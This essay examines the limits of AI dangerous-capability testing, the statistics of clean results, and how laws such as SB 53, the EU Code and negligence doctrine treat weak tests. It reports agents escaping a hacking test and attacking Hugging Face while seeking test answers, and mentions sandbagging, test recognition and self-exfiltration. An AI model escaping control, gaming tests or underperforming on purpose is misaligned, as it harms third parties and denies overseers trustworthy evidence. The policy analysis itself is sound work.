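Suppose Heron's developer had sent its filter only 50 dangerous requests, and the filter had blocked them all. If each request had a probability *p* of getting through, the chance of all 50 being blocked would be (1 − *p*)^50. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest value of *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence. For *n* requests, all blocked, that value is approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So even after the filter blocks all 50 requests, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 6%.

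In the original example, 3 requests in 1,000 got through. If that was the true rate, there was an 86% chance that none would have got through in a test of 50 requests.

| Trials without a success | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of at least one success in 20 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Over 99% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 70% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 18% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2% |

Sending a filter 3,000 automated requests is fairly cheap. On UK AISI's hardest practice network, 3,000 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per run would cost about $500,000, and no one will run 3,000 laboratory trials with novices.

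The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble what an attacker would do. A developer learns little more from fifty rewordings of one jailbreak than from a single attempt. Extra trials also don't correct for a small token budget or a model that recognizes the test, since these flaws affect every trial.

It is much easier to establish that a model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one. If a model writes one working exploit for a hardened browser, it has the ability, even if it failed many times before. If it fails every time, the cause could be poor prompts, too little computing power, safeguards that still make it refuse, or deliberate underperformance. Testers have to exclude all of these before they can conclude that the model lacks the ability. OpenAI makes a similar point about its alignment tests, acknowledging that an absence of observed failures "does not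 establish reliability across settings".

Positive results can also mislead, but testers can usually check them with new tasks or a harder target, as OpenAI did when it rebuilt ExploitBench from more recent flaws. If a model repeatedly fails the tasks, no comparable check can prove that it is safe.

### How long testers get

There is little public evidence on testing time. Reed and colleagues say that testing before release sometimes happens under "significant time constraints", citing a 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had sharply cut its testing time. More recent figures come mostly from outside evaluators. For GPT-6.2 Astra, UK AISI spent four days on its hardest network test, and SecureBio had about two and a half weeks for its biological tests.

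UK AISI found a danger in four days of testing because the model broke into the network every time, but four days would have been a poor basis for declaring a weaker model safe. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours per run on the same network, so a tester doing one run at a time would finish only two in four days. Testers can run many copies at once, but they still need time to read the results, notice what went wrong and try again with better prompts. A short deadline therefore does the most harm when early results look reassuring.

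### How much a reader can check

Many of these problems would matter less if outsiders could see how a developer ran its tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, with 28 criteria in six categories. A report should explain which threat a test relates to, how the developer built and scored it, how hard testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, how the model performed, how people performed for comparison, and how the developer interpreted the results. The last category includes how much time staff had to interpret the results before release.

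Reed and colleagues, who also helped write the standard, applied it to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report partly or fully met 16 of the 23 criteria in their summary, and none met the other seven. No report gave an example question, full details of how testers elicited the model's capabilities, or a concrete account of which results would have changed the developer's conclusion. A single test usually met far fewer criteria than the three reports met between them. Gemini's best-documented tests met only 5 of the 19 criteria that applied.

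These omissions can change what a reader concludes. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which made it look like a modest improvement. Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts and found that the model had beaten the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest.

The three reports date from spring 2025, before the standard existed, and those who wrote them may do better now. The comparison also left out red teaming and uplift studies. Still, it suggests that readers could learn a model's score from a fairly good report but could seldom tell whether a more determined tester would have got a higher one. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers who withhold questions or prompts give the full details to an independent party, who could say publicly whether the testing followed good practice.

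### How a law could allow for weak tests

Legislators can write a testing duty in several ways, and the weaknesses of the tests affect some of them much more than others.

| Type of duty | What Heron's developer might have to do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Remove refusals, raise the budget until the score levels off, and use more than one question format | Officials must judge whether the effort was serious |
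| Reporting quality | Publish the 57% with the tools, budget and number of attempts behind it | The developer can accurately describe a poor test |
| Repeated testing | Test again when better tools appear or computing gets cheaper | It comes too late if people have already downloaded the model |
| Outcome | Keep Heron off the market unless it scores below 50% | The developer gains by testing badly |

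Several researchers have proposed rules of the first two types. Gringras wants regulators to require both multiple-choice and open-ended versions of safety tests, and to have agents tested with a scaffold that splits up their tasks. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that developers should publish a capability result as a lower bound and disclose the test conditions. It would also require thorough elicitation before developers release a model that anyone can download. *The Evaluation Differential* proposes an audit that produces a restricted claim instead of a score. For Heron, the claim might be that the model stayed below the threshold with a stated budget and set of tools. An official would be unlikely to mistake that for a finding that the model was safe.

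The evidence favors legal duties to follow a testing process and report on it, combined with repeated testing. A regulator can require a developer to make a serious effort and describe it fully without assuming that the resulting score is accurate. A duty based on outcomes, which required models to be certified as safe, would rely on the kind of result that current tests are worst at providing.

A duty based on test results is easier to defend if only dangerous results have legal effect. A dangerous result would oblige the developer to add safeguards or delay release, while a clean result would bring neither official approval nor protection from liability. This would answer most of the objection about false assurance, but on its own it would penalize developers for testing thoroughly. The rule would also need a minimum standard of testing effort and, preferably, evaluators whom the developer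 did not choose.

Opponents could still be right that a legal duty will not improve tests. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, but publication was mostly voluntary at the time. The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's testing duties since August 2026, so researchers could now use STREAM to compare developers' reports from before and after that date. If the reports improved no faster than before, supporters would have to give up one of their main arguments.

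An independent team could measure how often tests miss a danger by spending six months retesting 20 models that their developers had placed below a threshold, using bigger budgets and current tools. If six or seven were above it, a legal pass mark would be indefensible. If none were, a true error rate of up to about 14% would still be possible, but regulators could reasonably give clean results more weight than they deserve today.

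Developers could also find out how much it matters that models recognize tests. OpenAI has compared Astra with its predecessor in a simulation built from more than 54,000 coding tasks done inside the company. It could then compare how often Astra misbehaves in tests with how often OpenAI's monitors catch it misbehaving on similar work for real users. If the two rates were close for several generations of models, alignment tests would deserve considerably more trust. If models behaved much worse in real use, a legal duty would have to rely more on monitoring after release.

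## How current practice measures up to each legal duty

A new legal duty changes little if companies already do what it requires. One way to check is to compare the laws line by line with a recent system card. Anthropic's card of 1 September 2026 suits this because METR has examined several related documents. The card covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different levels of safeguards.

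Anthropic has two safety frameworks, but California can enforce only one of them as a framework under SB 53. The Frontier Compliance Framework is the company's compliance document for SB 53 and other regulations, while the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy "remains our voluntary safety policy", according to Anthropic. If Anthropic broke a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy, California could not fine it for breaking its SB 53 framework, but the state could still argue that the promise had misled the public.

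### Duties already in force

In the tables below, "met" means public documents show the company doing what the law requires, and "partly met" means they show only part of it. These ratings are interpretations of the documents, and a court or regulator with more information might disagree.

| Law | Duty | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish a safety framework | Met | The Frontier Compliance Framework is public |
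| SB 53 | Cover internal use in the framework | Partly met | Anthropic describes its reviews in its risk report, but a critic says the framework has nothing binding on internal use |
| SB 53 | Follow the framework | Cannot tell | The law requires no outside check |
| SB 53 | Publish a report with each new model | Met | The card describes the tests, the thresholds and METR's part |
| SB 53 | Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Cannot tell | Readers would need the unpublished results |
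| SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Cannot tell | Reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53 | Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Cannot tell | The summaries go to the same office |
| SB 53 | Give staff an anonymous way to report dangers | Cannot tell | Only staff can see how well it works |
| EU Code | Assess all four named risks | Partly met | Public results say little about nuclear and radiological weapons |
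| EU Code | Use state-of-the-art tests | Cannot tell | Readers cannot see how hard the testers tried |
| EU Code | Give independent evaluators enough time | Partly met | METR had ten business days for its own tests |
| EU Code | Send the AI Office a full Model Report | Cannot tell | The report is confidential |
| EU Code | Protect the model's weights against stated threats | Cannot tell | Publishing the details would help thieves |

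An outsider cannot judge compliance with eight of the thirteen duties. In several cases legislators intended this, because the information goes to officials who can act on it. The AI Office should know whether Anthropic's Model Report is complete, and California's emergency office should know whether the summaries arrive on time. But no official routinely receives evidence about whether Anthropic follows its own framework.

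The Code's rule on evaluators is easier to check. Kodama and Chen note that it recommends at least twenty business days of access before release. METR had half that time to test Mythos 5.1, and SecureBio had fifteen business days between receiving OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report. Neither case proves a breach, because twenty days is a recommendation, other evaluators may have had longer, and the exception for similarly safe models may apply. Still, if the AI Office treated twenty days as the normal minimum, both companies would have to start outside testing earlier or release later.

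Anthropic may have told the AI Office more about the four named risks than it published, particularly about nuclear weapons. The card for the next model includes some material on harmful manipulation. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section on malicious influence campaigns, but testing whether a model will help run such a campaign covers only part of that risk.

The Code's security rule requires a company to state which attackers it will keep away from its model weights. These must include at least insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state. Kodama and Chen point out that a model trying to copy itself out of the company counts as an insider. Readers cannot check this protection from a system card, though an auditor with access to the building could.

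California gives developers fifteen days to report a critical safety incident, starting when they discover it. If the January break-in that Anthropic overlooked for seven months counted as one, the fifteen days would have started only in August. The law also defines these incidents narrowly. Kodama and Chen list death or injury from loss of control, a catastrophic risk that materializes, theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, and a model's deception of its developer to get around controls. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

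### Duties that have not yet started

The New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027, and the Illinois audits begin a year later. The Massachusetts provisions are still being negotiated. For all three states, the marks show whether Anthropic's practice in 2026 would already meet the requirements.

| Law and status | Duty | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE (enacted) | Publish a framework and release reports | Met | New York requires nearly the same content as California |
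| RAISE (enacted) | Register with the state | Cannot tell | Registration is not due until the law takes effect |
| RAISE (enacted) | Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Cannot tell | Nobody has had to meet this deadline yet |
| SB 315 (enacted) | Publish a framework | Met | The Californian document should largely serve |
| SB 315 (enacted) | Have an outside audit every year | Not met | METR's reviews assess risk, not compliance |
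| Massachusetts (proposed) | Publish a risk report every 180 days | Partly met | The August report covers an unreleased model, but METR found part of its argument inadequate |
| Massachusetts (proposed) | Have an independent evaluation every 120 days | Partly met | METR's October reviews covered misalignment and automated research |
| Massachusetts (proposed) | Have an outside audit every year | Not met | The same gap as in Illinois |

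The New York and Illinois laws would require very little change to Anthropic's published documents. AEI groups both laws with California's because all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Kodama and Chen thought in January that New York required a more detailed framework, but Gluck's later comparison found little difference. The shorter deadline for reporting incidents could matter more in practice, because a company that needs two weeks to establish what its agent did would have to report the incident before it had finished investigating.

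The audit required by Illinois would be new for Anthropic, because METR has not checked whether the company kept each promise in its framework. Anthropic agreed to hire an auditor under the White House accord. If that auditor's job includes checking compliance with the framework, Anthropic could get a year's practice before Illinois requires an audit.

Massachusetts's requirements would change current practice the most, even for a company that already publishes risk reports and invites reviewers. Anthropic would need biological and cyber evaluators as well as METR, and it would have to give up its power to veto their reports. It would probably also have to publish more of the evidence on automated research that it redacted from METR's assessment.

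### How other companies' frameworks score

Anthropic publishes more than most developers, so its results are a poor guide to the industry. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave a score, supporting quotations and reasons for each company on each criterion.

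The scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best practice found anywhere in the industry on every criterion. A regulator could therefore demand much more than most companies now promise while asking only for things that at least one company has already tried.

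That argument is weaker for testing itself. In risk governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them, a company that combined the best current practices would score 75%, against a median of 20%. In risk analysis and evaluation, it would score only 39%, against a median of 17%. A law that required every company to copy the best current practice would therefore improve oversight considerably more than testing.

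Some findings bear directly on SB 53. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most used phrases such as "as appropriate" to describe major decisions like pausing development. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also found revisions that weakened earlier commitments without clear justification. SB 53 requires developers to justify material changes, which should make such revisions easier to spot.

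Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their study graded documents rather than behavior, checked whether commitments were present rather than how good they were, and relied on judgement in scoring. They were all at SaferAI, a group that promotes stronger risk management, and the criteria follow a proposal that one of them, Siméon Campos, helped write. A company could reasonably reject that proposal. The grades also don't measure compliance with SB 53, which sets no minimum threshold and requires no internal audit, so a framework that scores 18% could satisfy the law in full. Anthropic's grade is for its older policy, not the compliance framework it published for SB 53.

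An earlier study that Stelling wrote with another group, *Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (2025), went through the third draft of the Code measure by measure and collected matching passages from the public documents of more than a dozen companies, but gave no scores. For most measures, at least five companies had published something relevant, which weakens the complaint that the Code invented its duties from nothing. But a relevant sentence in one document does not establish compliance, which the study did not assess, and the final Code differs from the draft.

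The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns against risks from advanced AI, grades companies more broadly in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts reviewed evidence on 35 indicators in six areas and gave letter grades. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Z.ai, Meta and DeepSeek each received a D, and Alibaba Cloud a D−. No company received higher than a D for its plans to keep control of much more capable systems.

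One of the index's evidence sheets compares measures from the EU Code with the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but it shows no frameworks for the three Chinese companies. The sheet helps a regulator see where to start asking questions. The overall grades are much less useful for this because they combine safety testing with unrelated matters and depend on how each expert weighs them. The institute has also called for a ban on developing superintelligence, so a developer might well dispute its choice of indicators.

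All three studies date from 2025, before anyone could enforce SB 53 or the Code, so they are a useful baseline. If someone applied the same 65 criteria to the current frameworks, the change in the median would be a first indication of whether the laws had made companies promise more.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High risk in cybersecurity, and its framework required safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before release.

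OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, although it also called the wording "ambiguous". It wrote in the model's safety report that the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, according to Fortune. On that reading, a model that was very capable at hacking would not need the extra safeguards if it could not work alone for long.

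The dispute shows that compliance can depend on how a framework is worded. If OpenAI's explanation only clarified what the framework had always meant, the company did nothing wrong. But if it narrowed the promise, OpenAI had changed its framework and should have published and justified the change, as SB 53 requires. The Midas Project could not take the question to court, because only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Stelling and colleagues observe that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework. A court ruling on wording like OpenAI's would help every developer by making this clearer.

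### California's case against OpenAI

The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 was a much more serious test of SB 53, but *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the attack fell outside the law. It killed nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. One could argue that the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, but they had escaped during a test of their hacking skills, and the company would have disputed that this was deception. Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the stricter SB 1047 as a state senator, thinks the law should have covered the attack.

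California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), his office announced a subpoena to OpenAI and said the state was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with Californian law. Bonta sued on 16 November.

The suit relies on two older and broader laws, one prohibiting unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and the other covering public nuisances, which interfere with rights that a whole community shares. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Johnson's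 *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) adds that the state accuses the company of stonewalling its investigations.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also objects that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while it experiments with its models. This criticism is weak on its own, since good capability tests require doing so. The complaint is stronger where it alleges that OpenAI ran such models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and that by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

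*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, as saying that the suit appears to single out the company for a challenge every major lab has identified. Pusateri also points to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since July. According to Xinhua, OpenAI is building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. OpenAI says the attack did not affect customer data. Hugging Face says the agents accessed five customers' datasets while apparently looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

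The fines could be small or large, depending on how a court counts violations. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, so they would owe $400,000 together if a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation. In cases about misleading statements, California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person who received the statement, which would produce a far larger total. The state also wants any profits from the alleged violations.

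A court order could matter more than the money. If the state wins, a judge could tell OpenAI how to isolate its test systems and how closely to monitor them, choices that SB 53 leaves to the company. The order would bind only OpenAI, but other developers would probably study it. Evidence from the case could also show how a developer's tests work from day to day, which no system card does.

The European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's testing duties for only four months. It would normally begin by asking a company for documents, and neither side has to make the request public. A lack of public cases in the first months would therefore be weak evidence that companies are complying.

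### What negligence law already requires

A company can also owe damages for careless testing where no AI statute applies. In US law, someone who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant breached it by acting less carefully than a reasonable person or firm would have, that the breach caused them harm, and that the harm is of a kind the law compensates.

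States already use this law against AI companies. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026 on grounds that include common-law negligence, according to PPC Land (2026). That case concerns harm to people who used ChatGPT. The first element, duty of care, would be harder to establish in a case about catastrophic risk, because the victims might never have dealt with the developer, and courts have not settled what an AI company owes strangers when someone else uses its model to attack them.

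A defendant often cannot avoid responsibility by blaming a criminal if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless, as when a landlord ignores a broken lock and a burglar walks in. Frontier developers would find it particularly hard to argue that a terrorist attack using their models was unforeseeable, since their own frameworks describe terrorists using the models to make weapons.

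The type of damage can also be an obstacle to a negligence claim. Courts readily compensate injury and destroyed property, but they usually reject negligence claims from people who have lost only money and had no prior relationship with the defendant. If a model helped to shut down a port, a sailor hurt in the confusion would have a much better claim than a shop that lost sales because it ran out of stock.

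*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) notes that the EU dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025. Victims in the EU still depend largely on national law for claims about careless testing.

### Custom and the case of the tugboats

The second element, breach, depends on what a reasonable developer would have tested. Judges often look at what others in the same business do. But in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held that common practice does not settle the question, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt precautions.

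In March 1928 two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing barges of coal from Virginia to New York. A gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio stations had broadcast warnings of the storm, and other tugs had heard them and taken shelter, but these two had no working receivers. The owners argued that tug companies did not generally supply radios.

Judge Learned Hand accepted that tugs did not customarily carry radio receivers, but still held the tugs liable. He wrote that common practice is usually prudent, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. A receiver was cheap, reasonably reliable and plainly useful to a tug at sea. Courts therefore treat an industry's custom as evidence of reasonable care, but make the final decision themselves.

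Kierans and colleagues conclude from this line of cases that voluntary AI standards already have some legal force. A court could use the risk framework from the US standards agency, NIST, to judge a company that never agreed to follow it. That seems right, but a court could rarely tell from a general risk-management framework whether a company should have run a particular biology test. The Frontier Model Forum's more technical briefs might be better evidence. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, developers also could not protect themselves just by agreeing on a low standard.

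Hand later put the reasoning into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A precaution is required if *B* < *PL*, where *B* is the burden of taking it, *P* is the probability of the accident it would prevent and *L* is the size of the loss. Courts seldom put real figures into the formula, but it makes clear what the two sides would argue about.

### A developer that skips a test its rivals run

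Suppose Heron's developer had skipped its uplift study, although all its main rivals ran one, and a group had later used Heron to make a weapon. A claimant could fairly easily argue breach. The rivals' system cards would show that the test was practical and affordable, and their staff could explain why they thought it necessary. The developer would need a good reason for leaving it out, such as a better test of its own. Its position would be worse if it had promised in its own framework to run the study.

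Causation would be much harder to prove, because the victims would normally have to show that the study would more likely than not have prevented the attack. Even if the completion rates in the invented example (12% without Heron and 28% with it) were correct, a study of that size would have only about a 52% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Suppose there was then a 90% chance that the developer would have added a filter, and an 80% chance that the filter would have stopped this group. The chance that the study would have prevented the attack is 0.52 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 37%. On these figures the victims would lose, even though the developer had been less careful than every competitor.

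Claimants would have one good reply, which is that nobody knows what the study would have found because the developer failed to run it. Courts have occasionally shifted the burden of proof when evidence was missing for this kind of reason. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son had drowned in a motel pool that had neither the lifeguard nor the warning sign that California law required. Nobody saw how it happened, and the state's Supreme Court made the owners prove that their failure was not the cause. If a court treated a skipped test the same way, the developer would have to show that the study would have made no difference, and it would probably fail because it would lack the evidence too. However, the motel had broken a safety statute, so the comparison would be strongest where a law required the test.

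### An industry in which nobody runs the test

No frontier developer has published a large laboratory trial of whether its current model helps trained biologists, who may be more dangerous than novices. If no developer runs such a trial, a developer sued over an attack by a biologist who used its model could reasonably argue that it followed industry custom. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, though, it could not win on that argument alone.

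The victims would have to show that the developer could have run the trial and that it was worth the cost. Active Site's trial of novices would help them, since it proved that researchers can run such a trial. The developer would reply that a trial takes too long to fit between releases and that Active Site's result was too imprecise to guide a decision.

Under Hand's formula, whether skipping a test is negligent depends heavily on how well the test works. If a trial costs $10 million, including the delay, and releasing the model without it carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that does $200 billion of damage, the expected loss is $20 million. A trial that reliably prevented the attack would be worth running, and skipping it would be negligent. But a trial with only a 30% chance of leading to safeguards that prevented the attack would save $6 million on average, less than it costs. The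 result also depends heavily on the 1 in 10,000 probability, which nobody can estimate with much confidence. If the probability were 1 in 1,000, the weaker trial would save $60 million on average, well above its cost.

The tug owners had a weaker defense than AI developers would have, because radio was an established technology and other captains had used it to escape the same storm. Many of the tests that critics want from AI developers are still experimental, especially those for deception and sabotage, and a court would be reluctant to blame a company for omitting a method that specialists distrust. A company that ignored a cheap and proven precaution, such as disconnecting a hacking test from the internet, could expect much less sympathy, even if its competitors had been equally careless.

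If Anthropic or Google ran a trial with trained biologists and published a clear result, every other developer would find it harder to explain in court why it had not done the same. Stelling and colleagues similarly argue that one company's commitment in a framework is evidence against the claim that such commitments are impractical. Developers might therefore hesitate to go first, since proving that a test works also raises the standard by which a court may judge their own next release.
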